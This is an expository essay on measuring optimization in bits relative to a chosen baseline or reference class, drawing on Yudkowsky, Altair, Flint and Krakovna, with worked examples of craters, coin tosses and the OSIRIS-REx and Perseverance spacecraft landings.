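# Reference classes and the relativity of optimization

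## How optimization is measured against a set of alternatives

In agent foundations, the branch of theory that looks for exact accounts of goals and agents, optimization means that a system's state moves up an ordering. A state (or outcome) is one complete way the system can be or end up, and an ordering ranks states from worse to better by some criterion. This sense is wider than the one in numerical optimization, where a program searches for the minimum of a function, and it does not require preferences. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page from the wiki of the research group Dovetail, counts a ball rolling down a hill as optimizing, although the ball has no preference for the bottom. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) gives an even plainer example, a container of gas that starts with one kind of molecule in each half. If its states are ranked by entropy, a measure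 of disorder, the state moves up the ranking as the gases mix, and no part of the container is responsible for the change.

Any two states in the ordering must be comparable, though they can tie. If b ranks above a and c above b, then c must rank above a. The ordering doesn't express how much better one state is than another. Measures that use numbers for this (utilities) come up later, in the discussion of the best of many answers from a language model.

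An ordering is enough to tell whether a system's state has risen, but *Order-theoretic optimization* notes that comparing how strongly two systems optimize typically requires further structure, such as a probability measure. A measure of optimization therefore takes three inputs: the states, the ordering, and a baseline, which gives the probabilities the alternatives would have if no optimization took place. An outcome's comparison set, or reference class, is the set of alternatives against which one judges it.

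### Yudkowsky's definition

The standard measure comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who set it out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the outcome x that the system reached and collect every state that ranks at least as high. This collection is the target set, T(x). Then find the baseline probability P of landing anywhere in it:

bits of optimization = log₂ (1 / P(T(x))) = −log₂ P(T(x))

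If there are finitely many states and all are equally likely, P(T(x)) is the size of the target set divided by the number of states. A smaller target set therefore gives a higher score.

Yudkowsky used a logarithm because the numbers involved are so large. Someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. With a logarithm to base two, a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion outcome about 40, and each additional bit means the target is half as large. The logarithm also lets the scores of independent processes be added. A system that hits a target of probability 1/4 in one process and a target of probability 1/8 in another has hit a joint target of probability 1/32, which scores 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

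When scores are added, a machine that solves the same small puzzle twice, starting afresh each time, earns double the score, though it is no stronger a solver. The total is better read as the amount of optimization done than as a rating of the optimizer. Yudkowsky made the related observation that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue put in their optimization effort once, when they built it, whereas the program has to optimize each game separately.

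The phrase "in the absence of optimization" sets the baseline in the definition. The score measures how surprised someone who believes no optimizer is around would be to learn that the outcome ranks this high. Yudkowsky concluded that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimizers, but a commenter on the essay pointed out that this does not quite follow. Suppose one knows beforehand that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits has a target set of probability 1/1,024, yet it is evidence against the presence of an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done far better. The inference depends on how probable the actual outcome is with an optimizer compared with how probable it is without one, and the score reflects only the second probability.

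### Eight outcomes, then sixteen

Suppose a system can end in any of eight states, all equally likely in the baseline and ranked without ties. The target set contains every state at least as good as the one the system reaches. If the system reaches the best state, the set contains only that state and the score is log₂(8/1) = 3 bits. If it reaches the second best, the set contains two states and the score is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. If it reaches the worst, the set contains all eight and the score is 0.

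If we add eight more outcomes to the list, all worse than the original eight, and still count every outcome as equally likely, the target sets stay the same and the total number of outcomes doubles.

| Outcome reached | Outcomes at least as good | Bits, list of 8 | Bits, list of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second best | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Third best | 3 | 1.42 | 2.42 |
| Fourth best | 4 | 1 | 2 |
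| Eighth best | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Every score has gone up by one bit, although the system behaved as before and reached the same outcome. Only the list is longer. Tim Tyler had already complained in the comments on the 2008 essay that the metric seemed to be mostly "a function of the size of the problem space". For example, suppose the ordering favours small numbers and a program prints 0, which is the best possible answer and an obvious one. If the printer handles numbers of up to ten digits, 0 ranks above ten billion possibilities and the program scores about 33 bits. With a printer that handles twenty digits, the same 0 scores about 66.

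The inflation occurs because counting outcomes treats them as equally probable, so adding outcomes moves probability onto the new ones. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead uses a default distribution, which represents what one expects if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Two bits then means that the default probability of doing this well was 1/4, however many outcomes there are. Adding eight bad outcomes with a default probability of zero changes no scores. If the new outcomes have a total probability of ε and the old ones keep their proportions, every old score rises by log₂ (1/(1 − ε)). This increase is one bit when ε is 1/2, as in the table, and about 0.0014 bits when ε is 1/1000.

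This is an improvement, but somebody still has to supply the default distribution. One commenter on that essay gave the example of tacos, which are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. The baseline should therefore make "have a taco" less probable in the desert, so that getting one there scores more. But to know how much less probable, one must already know what makes the task harder, which is close to what the measure was supposed to determine. The commenter called finding the default distribution "the entire problem, basically". That seems only slightly too strong, because the definition turns a baseline into a score but includes no method for choosing the baseline.

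### Three coins

When outcomes tie, each one's target set includes the others. For example, tossing three fair coins gives eight possible sequences, each with probability 1/8, which fall into four ranks when ordered by number of heads. Three heads has a target set of one sequence and scores 3 bits. The target set for two heads contains four sequences, the three with two heads and the one with three, so two heads scores 1 bit. One head scores log₂ (8/7), about 0.19 bits, and no heads scores 0.

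A perfect run of N heads in N tosses scores N bits, or one bit per head. Any mixed result scores less than one bit per head, because the ordering does not distinguish which coins came up heads, so the target set includes every sequence with the same number of heads.

### Absolute and relative optimization

In these examples the score belongs to a single state and not to a change. Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, calls it the absolute optimization of the state, which *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* restates as the number of bits it takes to describe how far up the ordering the state lies. Write p(x) for the baseline probability of all states ranked at least as high as x. Then

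Ω(x) = log₂ (1 / p(x))

The worst state scores zero on this scale, and a state in the middle of a long list scores about 1 bit. Chance alone would therefore usually produce a small positive score.

Since optimization is supposed to be movement, Altair also defines relative optimization, the difference in score between the state y where the system ended and the state x where it began:

Ω(y | x) = Ω(y) − Ω(x) = log₂ (p(x) / p(y))

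Relative optimization is zero if the system stays in the same state or moves between tied states. It is never negative for a move up the ordering, and reversing a move changes only the sign. If the system starts from the worst state, p(x) is 1 and relative optimization equals absolute optimization. All of this assumes the same baseline probabilities at the start and the end. If an observer revises them in between, the two quantities being subtracted are no longer comparable.

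Relative optimization answers part of Tyler's complaint. A move from fourth best to best is worth 3 − 1 = 2 bits in the list of eight and 4 − 2 = 2 bits in the list of sixteen, because adding worse outcomes at the bottom shrinks p(x) and p(y) by the same factor. Adding outcomes elsewhere can change the value. If the eight additions go between the best state and the old second best, twelve states are at least as good as the starting point and one is at least as good as the end, so the same move is worth log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits.

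### What a baseline can and cannot change

If the ordering is fixed, no choice of baseline can make a better state score lower than a worse one. Suppose y ranks above x. Every state at least as good as y is also at least as good as x, so the target set of y is a subset of the target set of x. A subset cannot have a higher probability than the set containing it, so p(y) ≤ p(x) and Ω(y) ≥ Ω(x). The two scores are equal if the baseline gives zero probability to every state ranked at least as high as x but below y.

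The size of the score depends on the baseline probabilities, even when the ranking of outcomes stays the same. If the three coins are biased so that each lands heads nine times in ten, three heads has a baseline probability of 0.729 and scores 0.46 bits, down from 3. Two heads drops from 1 bit to 0.04. The scores fall because three heads, which was unlikely with fair coins, is now the most likely result.

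The baseline also affects how different systems compare. Three heads from fair coins (3 bits) scores higher than the second best of eight equally likely outcomes (2 bits), but three heads from the biased coins scores lower. Sharing a list of outcomes does not settle the comparison if the systems act with some randomness. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* describes two agents. The first reaches the best state half the time and the third best half the time; the second reaches the second best state with probability 0.99 and the fourth best with probability 0.01. The ordering alone cannot rank them, but their average bits can, which is how *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action. With eight equally likely states, the first agent averages 2.21 bits and the second 1.99. If the baseline instead gives 1/16 to the best state, 1/16 to the second best, 3/8 to the third and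 the remaining half to the five below, the top three states score 4, 3 and 1 bits. The first agent then averages 2.5 bits and the second just under 3, so the second now ranks higher even though the ordering, the list of states and both agents' behaviour are the same.

People measure optimization against baselines without noticing. Yudkowsky remarked that a human assessing a problem treats the obvious solutions as probable from the start and so gives them hardly any credit, even where a chimpanzee would find them very hard. He thought this partly explained why people in 2008 could look at working programs and report no progress in AI at all, since they were measuring from the level of an ordinary human rather than from random noise.

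Philosophers of probability have long known a version of this difficulty as the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes, and its probability can differ between them. A woman's chance of living to ninety, for example, differs depending on whether she is classed as a European, a smoker, or the daughter of two people who reached a hundred. Philosophers usually saw this as a defect of frequentism, which identifies probability with how often things happen in a class. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of the other main interpretations have the same problem, and that the accounts that escape it leave unclear why probability should guide anyone's beliefs or actions. He distinguished the metaphysical question of which number is the event's real probability from the epistemological question of which class to use when making a decision. The metaphysical question goes away once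 one accepts that probability is always conditional, but the epistemological one remains. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for those who predict a great many cases at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. Bits of optimization are conditional in the same way, since an outcome has a score only given a baseline, and the outcome someone wants to score is very often a single case.

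The measure depends on how outcomes are ranked and on the comparison set or baseline. If the coin results are ranked by tails instead of heads, three heads falls from 3 bits to 0, because it goes from the best result to the worst. If the ranking is still by heads but the biased coins replace the fair ones, three heads falls to 0.46 bits but remains the best result. Changing the comparison set or baseline, unlike changing the ordering, cannot reverse which of two states is better. Someone who can pick the ordering after seeing the result can give almost anything a high score, as when somebody names the target for a run of coin flips afterwards. Even two people who agree completely about what counts as better can differ by any number of bits if they disagree about what else might have happened.

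## A probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater

In 2023 Altair, who leads Dovetail, described an event that scores high against one comparison set and close to zero against another. Space probes drop onto a planet whose foggy atmosphere hides the surface. The senders know the planet's general shape but not its terrain, so they expect each probe to land where orbital mechanics predicts and stay near that spot. Instead, most of the probes roll far away and towards one another. The planet turns out to have huge craters, and the probes have rolled down the sides and stopped near the bottom.

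Altair ranks the probe's states by height, with lower counting as better. The senders compare the outcome with those on other landscapes. On a plain the probe would have stayed put, and on a hillside it would have rolled somewhere else, so they find it surprising that it ended at this particular low point. Someone with a map of the crater compares the outcome with those from other landing points in the same crater. The probe would roll to the bottom from all of them, so that person can predict the result.

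Altair thinks the comparison with other landscapes makes the crater interesting, and the fog is in the story to keep that comparison open. He adds that the more one assumes about a system, the less surprising its outcomes will be. This is a little too general, because someone who learns that a probe has spikes to hold it in place will find its arrival at the bottom more surprising.

### The score of one probe

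Suppose the crater is round with a radius of 1 km, and a probe stops 10 m from the centre. If points closer to the centre are lower and therefore better, the target set is a disc with a radius of 10 m. Its baseline probability depends on which outcomes the observer treats as equally likely.

| Baseline | Probability of stopping within 10 m | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal areas of the crater are equally likely | 1/10,000 | 13.3 |
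| Equal distances from the centre are equally likely | 1/100 | 6.6 |
| The slope is known, and 99 probes in 100 reach the disc | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The ground seems smooth, and 1 probe in 1,000 rolls away to a random part of this area | 1/10,000,000 | 23.3 |

If a probe stops at distance r from the centre of a crater of radius R, it scores 2 log₂ (R/r) bits when equal areas are weighted equally and log₂ (R/r) bits when equal distances from the centre are, so the first score is always double the second. Relative optimization doesn't remove this disagreement. A probe that lands 600 m from the centre and rolls to 10 m from it gains 11.8 bits by area and 5.9 by distance.

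The last row comes closest to the senders' expectations in Altair's story, since they think a probe will hardly move. It assumes that the spot was chosen in advance. The senders can't choose it because they don't know where the crater is, but they can see the probes gather. If every probe stops within 10 m of the centre, every later probe stops within 20 m of the first. Observers who are certain that the ground is smooth, and who treat each probe as equally likely to stop anywhere in an area the size of the crater, give each later probe a 1/2,500 chance of stopping that close to the first. Each later probe then scores 11.3 bits, and a cluster of ten scores about 102 bits.

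Now suppose the observers had initially allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the ground contains a crater that gathers every probe. The second probe scores 9.5 bits and raises the probability of a crater to about 71 per cent. The third scores half a bit, and the fourth almost nothing. The total can never exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because the whole cluster is at least as probable as the crater was at the start. The same ten probes therefore score about 10 bits instead of 102, even if the observers never see a map, because they had considered a crater possible.

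### Why "uniform" does not name one baseline

Equal areas and equal distances spread the probability differently, although both seem to favour no position over another. If equal distances are equally likely, the innermost 10 m of the crater is as probable as the ring between 990 m and 1,000 m, although the ring has 199 times the area. One could instead treat equal depths as equally likely, since the ranking is by depth. The score is then 6.6 bits in a conical crater, where depth changes in proportion to distance, and 13.3 bits in a crater with a parabolic cross-section, where depth changes with the square of the distance.

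The best-known version of this difficulty is Bertrand's paradox, which Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. He asked how likely it is that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre. If all distances of the midpoint from the centre are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the answer is 1/4, because a disc with half the radius has a quarter of the area. If the two ends of the chord are chosen at random on the circumference, the answer is 1/3. As scores, these are 1, 2 and 1.58 bits. The answers 1/2 and 1/4 come from the same calculations as the crater scores, with half the radius in place of a hundredth of it.

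"Uniform" has a definite meaning for a finite list of outcomes once someone has chosen the list. For a continuous quantity, one must also specify the variable over which the probability is uniform. Altair advises someone with partial knowledge to use the distribution with the greatest entropy (roughly, the most spread out) among those that fit what they know. But the entropy of a continuous distribution also depends on the variable. With no further information, the rule assigns equal probability to equal areas if one works in area, and to equal distances if one works in distance.

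Knowing how the probes arrive can settle the choice of baseline. If they fall straight down from a wide, even scatter, their paths don't depend on where the crater is, so it makes sense to treat equal areas as equally likely. If somebody sets each probe down at a random point on a straight track through the centre, it makes sense to treat equal distances along the track as equally likely. In both cases the baseline depends on how the probes land, which the word "uniform" does not specify.

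### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined an optimizing system without reference to surprise. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on, and the definition doesn't require that we can tell them apart. A ball in a valley and a probe in a crater both qualify. A capped bottle of water does not, because the water is already inside and the basin is no larger than the target set.

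One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly moves a guess downhill on a function. Here the function is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. The program starts from the guess x = 1. At each step it computes the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from the guess, stopping when the slope is nearly zero. If someone overwrites the guess during the run, the program continues from the new value and still reaches √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

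The basin is smaller than the one Flint describes, which contains every number the computer can represent. With his step size, the program reaches √2 from any guess between about a billionth and 15.9. From −1 it settles on −√2. From 0 it stops at once, because the slope there is zero, and from 30 each step overshoots by more than the one before.

A reviewer of the essay pointed out that the condition about disturbances is redundant. If a disturbance leaves the system inside its basin, the system still moves to the target, because it does so from every point in the basin. If the disturbance pushes the system out, the definition doesn't require it to reach the target. Without the condition, the definition describes an ordinary attractor from the theory of dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time by a rule), and Flint acknowledges the connection.

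Flint's emphasis on disturbances still affects how he compares systems. He imagines adding a robot to the valley whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The ball finishes where it would have finished without the robot, so the number of bits is the same if the baseline for its final position is the same. But the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it, so Flint counts the valley with the robot as the stronger optimizing system. He notes that the robot also adds weaknesses, since damage to its wiring or code can make the system fail.

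### What "smaller" means

This definition requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, and comparing their sizes requires a rule. Otherwise, the definition seems to need no observer, since probes roll to the bottom of a crater whether or not anyone has a map of it.

Containment does not depend on anyone's beliefs. The 10 m disc lies inside the 1 km disc, so it is smaller by this rule. But a target set that leaves out a single state of the basin is also smaller than the basin by this rule, and one commenter asked whether such a system would still qualify. Counting states does not help when positions are continuous, because multiplying distances from the centre by 100 pairs every point of the small disc with exactly one point of the large one, so neither has more points.

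Measuring how much smaller the target is requires a measure, which assigns a size to each set of states. As before, the target is 1/10,000 of the basin by area and 1/100 by distance. The choice of measure can matter far more than it does in the crater. The interval of guesses from a billionth to 15.9 contains about 0.8 per cent of the numbers a computer can store in the usual 64-bit format, because those numbers are much denser near zero. By length, the same interval is less than one part in 10³⁰⁷ of the range they cover.

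Flint himself relies on a measure when he argues that the universe's drift towards maximum entropy does not make it an optimizing system. If the disordered configurations were the target, they would fill almost the entire basin, because a configuration picked at random would almost certainly be a nearly uniform gas already. Picking one at random makes sense only if configurations of the universe have probabilities.

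Physics does supply a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, namely volume in phase space, which has one dimension for each position and momentum coordinate of each particle. In classical mechanics, any set of states keeps its phase-space volume as an isolated system evolves (Liouville's theorem). Daniel C explains in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) that this is a problem for a definition based on convergence. Different starting states must lead to different end states, so a large set cannot shrink into a small one. Part of the system can converge only if the rest spreads out over more states. In the crater, the probe's position converges, and the energy it loses goes into the disordered motion of atoms in the probe and the ground. Flint defines optimizing systems as physically closed, so if his definition is taken literally and convergence is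 measured by phase-space volume, no system qualifies.

In a world with finitely many states and a reversible rule, no two states lead to the same next state, so every run eventually returns to its start and repeats the same loop. Altair, in a comment on *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022), concluded that no long-term optimization is possible in such a world, because the system visits every state it can reach equally often. If the loop has eight states, for example, the system spends an eighth of its time in each, including the best and the worst.

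Optimization in such a world can only be temporary. Flint foresaw the related problem that anything in a sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays. He suggested either assuming an outside source of power or judging the system only up to some time T. Both fixes work, as does looking only at the probe's position and ignoring the atoms in the ground, but somebody has to choose the time limit, the boundary of the system or the variables. A crater attracts probes independently of any observer, but how small its target is depends on how someone describes the system.

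### Death and disorder as targets

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Krakovna and Kumar tried to define these terms exactly in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead by a simple rule. They call a pattern robust for some property within a set of surroundings if the grid comes to have that property whichever of those surroundings the pattern starts in. The largest set of surroundings where this holds is the basin of attraction. Their counterpart to the ball in a valley is the "eater", a pattern that absorbs gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid) and ends up alone on the grid. A pattern resembles an optimizing system more closely as the set of surroundings grows and the set of target states shrinks.

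They left "size" undefined because they had several candidates and none was clearly correct. One can count the states in a set, average the number of live cells in them, or use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. These measures can disagree about which of two sets is smaller. For example, a ten-by-ten board has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and about 96 per cent of them have between 40 and 60 live cells. If all states count equally, this set is large, and reaching it counts as only about 0.05 bits of optimization. But a very short program can list its members, so the set is small by Kolmogorov complexity. A set containing a single random-looking board is much smaller by counting, and reaching it counts as 100 bits, but it is larger by Kolmogorov complexity because the shortest program for it is about as long as a list of the board's 100 cells.

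*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* originally offered death and high entropy as examples of what a system might optimize for. A commenter objected that these end states are too large to be targets, because there are too many ways to be dead and high entropy covers most arrangements. Krakovna and Kumar replied that they had meant one particular state, the empty board, but agreed that death or disorder in general seems like a large target. They later dropped the empty board as well. They had included it because stray cells that cannot survive die off and leave the board empty, but they realized that any finite pattern withstands such cells in the same way, so every finite pattern would have qualified.

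The objection is convincing about entropy if the measure counts all arrangements equally. The mixing gas mentioned earlier moves up a ranking by entropy, but most of its possible states are mixed, so it scores about what chance alone would give it. Death is less clear because its score depends on which outcomes are counted. Only a tiny minority of the possible arrangements of an animal's atoms make a living animal, so death scores close to 0 bits if every arrangement counts equally. It scores 1 bit if the only outcomes are alive and dead and they are treated as equally likely.

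One critic of Flint's essay rejected the size requirement and argued that a system is a strong optimizer if it gets nearly everything into its target, however large the target is. Since only reliability matters by this standard, a process that always produces one of the 96 per cent of boards described above would count as a stronger optimizer than one that produces a single chosen board nine times in ten. Yet picking boards at random would hit the first target 96 per cent of the time and would almost never produce the chosen board.

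### Attractors as optimizers

A crater poses the opposite problem from death, because its target is small but few people would say that a hole in the ground optimizes anything. *Defining optimization*, another page of Dovetail's wiki, calls such cases "boring optimization". Most definitions will count every path that begins in a basin of attraction as optimization, whereas people usually care about optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive. Dovetail accepts that systems with attractors optimize, and considers agents the more interesting class of optimizers. Altair regards optimization as a weaker notion than agency, probably covering solar flares too, and wants to understand it first. In *About this wiki*, Altair presents such statements as the group's opinion, not as agreed results.

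This reply is reasonable, since a definition that excluded craters as uninteresting would have to specify who finds them uninteresting. But it means that calling something an optimizer conveys rather little. The reviewer who found the condition about disturbances redundant also complained that the class includes pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies from dangerous AI. The reviewer argues that an agent also learns, so it can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

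An ordinary probe reaches a given spot only if the ground slopes towards it, but a rover with instructions to drive there can reach it across a plain, over a hill or down the side of a crater. Flint observed that a microscopic change to a robot's memory can give it a new destination, while a change that small to a ball generally will not make it roll somewhere else. On flat ground, an observer with a perfect map still has to know the rover's instructions to predict where it will stop.

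## A capsule that comes back from space to a chosen site

In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair continues the story of the foggy planet with a later robotic mission, which collects samples there and loads them into a rocket that flies them back to Earth. A probe reaches the bottom of a crater almost regardless of how it works inside, but the rocket needs the right sensors, computers and cooling just to leave the ground. Altair considers the rocket's result much more impressive.

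The ranking has essentially two levels. States with the samples safely on Earth rank high, and all others tie at the bottom. Altair stresses that a state gets no credit for leading to a better one later, so samples in a rocket ready for launch rank no higher than samples lost in an explosion. The score for a successful return is therefore minus log₂ of the baseline probability that the samples end up safely on Earth.

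### Three baselines for one rocket

Altair suggests three baselines, each assuming more knowledge than the one before. Someone who knows nothing about the system could treat every position in a volume of space containing both planets as equally likely. Someone who knows how much energy the fuel will release could treat all outcomes that release that much energy as equally likely. Someone who also knows that the rocket will fly could treat all orbits that have this energy and pass through the launch site as equally likely.

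Altair does not calculate the scores, but we can estimate two of them. For the volume, we assume that the planet is 100 million km from Earth, that the volume is a ball of that radius centred on Earth, and that any point inside Earth counts as home. Earth fills about one part in four trillion of the ball, so getting home scores 41.8 bits. A ball twice as wide would add 3 bits for the same flight. For the orbits, we ignore gravity and assume that the rocket leaves in a straight line and is equally likely to go in any direction. Earth covers about a billionth of the sky as seen from the launch site, so hitting it scores 29.9 bits.

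The score against the energy baseline depends on what counts as one outcome. If an outcome is a complete arrangement of atoms, the fuel has vastly more ways to heat its surroundings than to lift a rocket, and a return scores far more than 41.8 bits. If an outcome is only the place where the samples end up, all the arrangements that leave them in the same place count as one, and the score is much lower.

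Altair concludes that there is not always a clear, objective way to measure optimization, because it is "relative to what you care about measuring against". The size of the score does depend on the comparison set, but when one set lies inside another, a simple rule gives the difference between the two scores.

### The rule for nested comparison sets

Let A be a large comparison set, B a smaller set inside it, and T a target set inside B. Write P(T) for the probability of the target under the baseline for A, and P(T | B) for its probability once we know that the outcome lies in B. Reaching T requires the outcome to lie in B and then, within B, to lie in T:

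P(T) = P(B) × P(T | B)

Taking minus log₂ of both sides gives

bits against A = bits against B + log₂ (1 / P(B))

The last term does not contain T, so moving from B to A adds the same number of bits for every target inside B, regardless of which craft reached it or how. Suppose equal areas are equally likely, and one capsule lands 10 km from the target while another lands 5 km from it. The second capsule scores 2 bits more because its target set has a quarter of the area. This difference is the same whether the comparison set is a desert, a continent or the whole planet, as long as the set contains both target discs.

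The rule requires the baseline for B to be the baseline for A with everything outside B removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. Altair's three baselines don't meet this condition, because they spread probability evenly over positions, outcomes of a given energy, and orbits, respectively. The 11.9-bit difference between the volume score and the orbit score therefore doesn't measure a single piece of information.

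The rule also shows when new information makes an outcome less surprising. If the information rules out only misses, T still lies inside B, so the score falls or stays the same. If it also rules out some hits, as with the spikes on the crater probe, T no longer lies inside B, so the score can rise.

### OSIRIS-REx

NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft collected material from the asteroid Bennu in October 2020, left in May 2021, and on 24 September 2023 released a capsule that landed on a military range in the Utah desert. According to NASA's *OSIRIS-REx Sample Capsule Released for Landing on Earth*, the spacecraft released the capsule about 100,000 km above the Earth's surface, about four hours before it entered the atmosphere.

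Engineers describe landing accuracy with an ellipse on the ground, usually drawn so that the craft is very likely to come down inside it. *Entry, Descent, and Landing Analysis for the OSIRIS-REx Sample Return Capsule* (Francis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) gives two ellipses for OSIRIS-REx: a design ellipse of 84 by 20 km, which the mission used before launch, and a final forecast ellipse of 30.1 by 13.7 km, which had a 99 per cent chance of containing the touchdown point. NASA's public announcements gave a landing zone of 58 by 14 km. The capsule landed inside all three. The Earth's surface area is about 510 million km², and the table treats equal areas of it as equally likely.

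| Target | Area | Bits against the whole Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Design ellipse | 1,319 km² | 18.6 |
| Public landing zone, taken as an ellipse | 638 km² | 19.6 |
| Final forecast ellipse | 324 km² | 20.6 |

If the landing zone lies inside the design ellipse, the rule for nested sets connects their scores. The zone has just under half the ellipse's area, so landing in it scores about 1 bit against the ellipse. Landing in the ellipse scores 18.6 bits against the Earth, and the two add up to 19.6, the zone's score against the Earth. Someone who assumes the capsule will come down on land, which covers about 29 per cent of the Earth, would take 1.8 bits off every score in the table.

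The engineers simulated 3,000 descents for each scenario, varying 46 inputs such as air density and parachute drag. In their forecast, the capsule had a 99 per cent chance of landing inside a particular ellipse. Landing there scores 0.01 bits against that forecast and 20.6 bits against the whole Earth.

One can also rank the landing by its distance from the predicted point, which it missed by 11.8 km. A disc of that radius scores 20.2 bits against the whole Earth. Relative to the forecast, however, the landing was rather poor. If the forecast errors followed a bell curve and the miss lay along the ellipse's long axis, about 94 per cent of forecast landings were at least as close to the centre, allowing for the ellipse's shape. That gives a score of 0.09 bits, compared with 1 bit for a landing of median accuracy.

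Francis and colleagues attribute most of the miss to thin air at high altitude. When they reran the simulation with the entry path, air density and winds reconstructed after the landing, the simulated capsule came down 2.7 km from the real one. A wiring mix-up had also reversed two signals, so the small stabilizing parachute opened more than three minutes late, but correcting the simulation for this shifted the landing point by only 0.4 km. An earlier study found that if no parachute opened, the average landing point would move by less than 100 m.

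If the ranking is by position, the parachutes therefore add almost nothing to the score. In Altair's ranking, which requires the samples to arrive safely, they may determine whether the landing counts as a success. The capsule from Genesis, an earlier sample-return mission, crashed into the ground when neither of its parachutes opened.

### When to fix the baseline

The probability of a landing in Utah changed during the flight, so the score also depends on the date of the forecast. Until 14 days before arrival, the navigators kept the spacecraft on a course that would miss the Earth, for safety, and aimed each burn of its thrusters at a closer pass (Wibben, Levine and colleagues, 2024, *OSIRIS-REx Earth Return & Entry*). The table shows what their simulations predicted after four of these burns if no further burn took place.

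| Latest burn | Aim | Chance without another burn | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Pass 10,000 km above the Earth | 5.75% of hitting the Earth anywhere | 4.1 |
| July 2023 | Pass 200 km above the Earth | Under 1% of hitting the Earth anywhere | Over 6.6 |
| 10 September 2023 | Enter the atmosphere | About 85% of entering at the required angle | 0.23 |
| 17 September 2023 | Correct the remaining error | 99.96% of entering at the required angle | 0.0006 |

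The score rises between the first two rows instead of falling steadily as the spacecraft approaches. The navigators could aim closer only as their errors shrank, and they chose each course so that the spacecraft would miss if they did nothing. The safer they made this default, the more bits the later burns could score. Test firings in the summer of 2022 made the default less safe than planned, leaving the spacecraft with a large chance of hitting the Earth. The navigators discovered this only afterwards and used the next scheduled burn to raise its course again.

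After that burn, Wibben and colleagues put the chance of hitting the Earth at zero. A chance of exactly zero would give the eventual landing an infinite score. Treating the chance as too small for their simulations to measure is more sensible, but the score then depends on how we estimate that chance.

We can use these forecasts to divide the credit among the burns. If a burn raises the chance of success from p to q, it contributes log₂ (q/p) bits. The burn of 10 September raised the chance of a correct entry from under 1 per cent to about 85 per cent, so it contributed at least 6.4 bits. The burn a week later added 0.23 bits. The contributions of successive burns add up to the total change because the chance after one burn is the starting point for the next.

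The capsule had no thrusters or any other way to steer. A mechanism on the spacecraft set it spinning at about 13 turns a minute to keep it stable, and from then on it fell. Twenty minutes later the spacecraft fired its engines to fly past the Earth. Someone who sets the baseline after the release, using the forecast for an unsteered fall, therefore credits the capsule with almost no bits of optimization. The spacecraft and its navigators did the optimizing, and they had finished aiming the capsule by the time it was released.

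Altair's relative optimization, the difference between the scores of two states, divides the credit differently. Until the capsule lands, the sample is still in space and shares the bottom rank with every other failure, so it scores zero. If the whole Earth remains the comparison set and the landing zone is the target, the score rises by all 19.6 bits between release and touchdown, when nobody is steering. This happens because states are ranked only by what they are now, so a rise in score does not show when the work was done. Altair allows an observer to revise the baseline during a journey, but relative optimization requires the same baseline for both states.

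The date alone is also not enough to fix the baseline, as the last burn shows. NASA's *OSIRIS-REx Makes Final Course Adjustment Before Sept. 24 Sample Delivery* reported that the burn changed the spacecraft's speed by 3 mm per second and moved the predicted landing point 12.5 km east, to the centre of the zone. The thin air then helped carry the capsule 11.8 km east-northeast of the final prediction. Without the burn, if everything else had gone the same way, this drift would nearly have cancelled the 12.5 km offset, and the capsule would have landed within a few kilometres of the centre.

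The burn therefore probably took the capsule farther from the centre, although it would have landed in the zone either way. Ordering it was still the right decision, because on 17 September, a week before the landing, nobody knew how thin the air would be. We should judge the burn's effect by comparing the landing with an uncorrected flight through the actual air, and the decision by what the navigators knew when they made it.

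### Perseverance and a landing that steers

NASA's Perseverance rover landed in Mars's Jezero Crater in February 2021. Its craft steered during the descent, using a technique that Curiosity had introduced at Mars in 2012. Mendeck and McGrew explain in *Post-Flight EDL Entry Guidance Performance of the 2011 Mars Science Laboratory Mission* that Curiosity's craft rolled from side to side to control how far it flew, with a method derived from the Apollo capsules. According to *MSL DSENDS EDL Analysis and Operations*, this let it remove errors that remained after the last course correction in space. A steered craft can therefore still improve on a baseline set at the top of the atmosphere, but only until it is too late in the descent for steering to help. Curiosity landed about 2.2 km from the expected point, partly because it had little time to correct its drift after its final change of direction.

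Engineers usually compare a Mars landing with earlier ones. *Zeroing in on the Target* (2021), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that built Perseverance, lays the landing ellipses of earlier missions over a picture of Jezero. Perseverance's ellipse measures 7.7 by 6.6 km, and Pathfinder's, from 1997, measures 200 by 70 km. The real ellipses were in different parts of Mars, but they form nested sets if we imagine that every mission aimed at the same spot, as the picture does. The table gives the score for landing inside Perseverance's ellipse, again assuming that landings are equally likely in equal areas.

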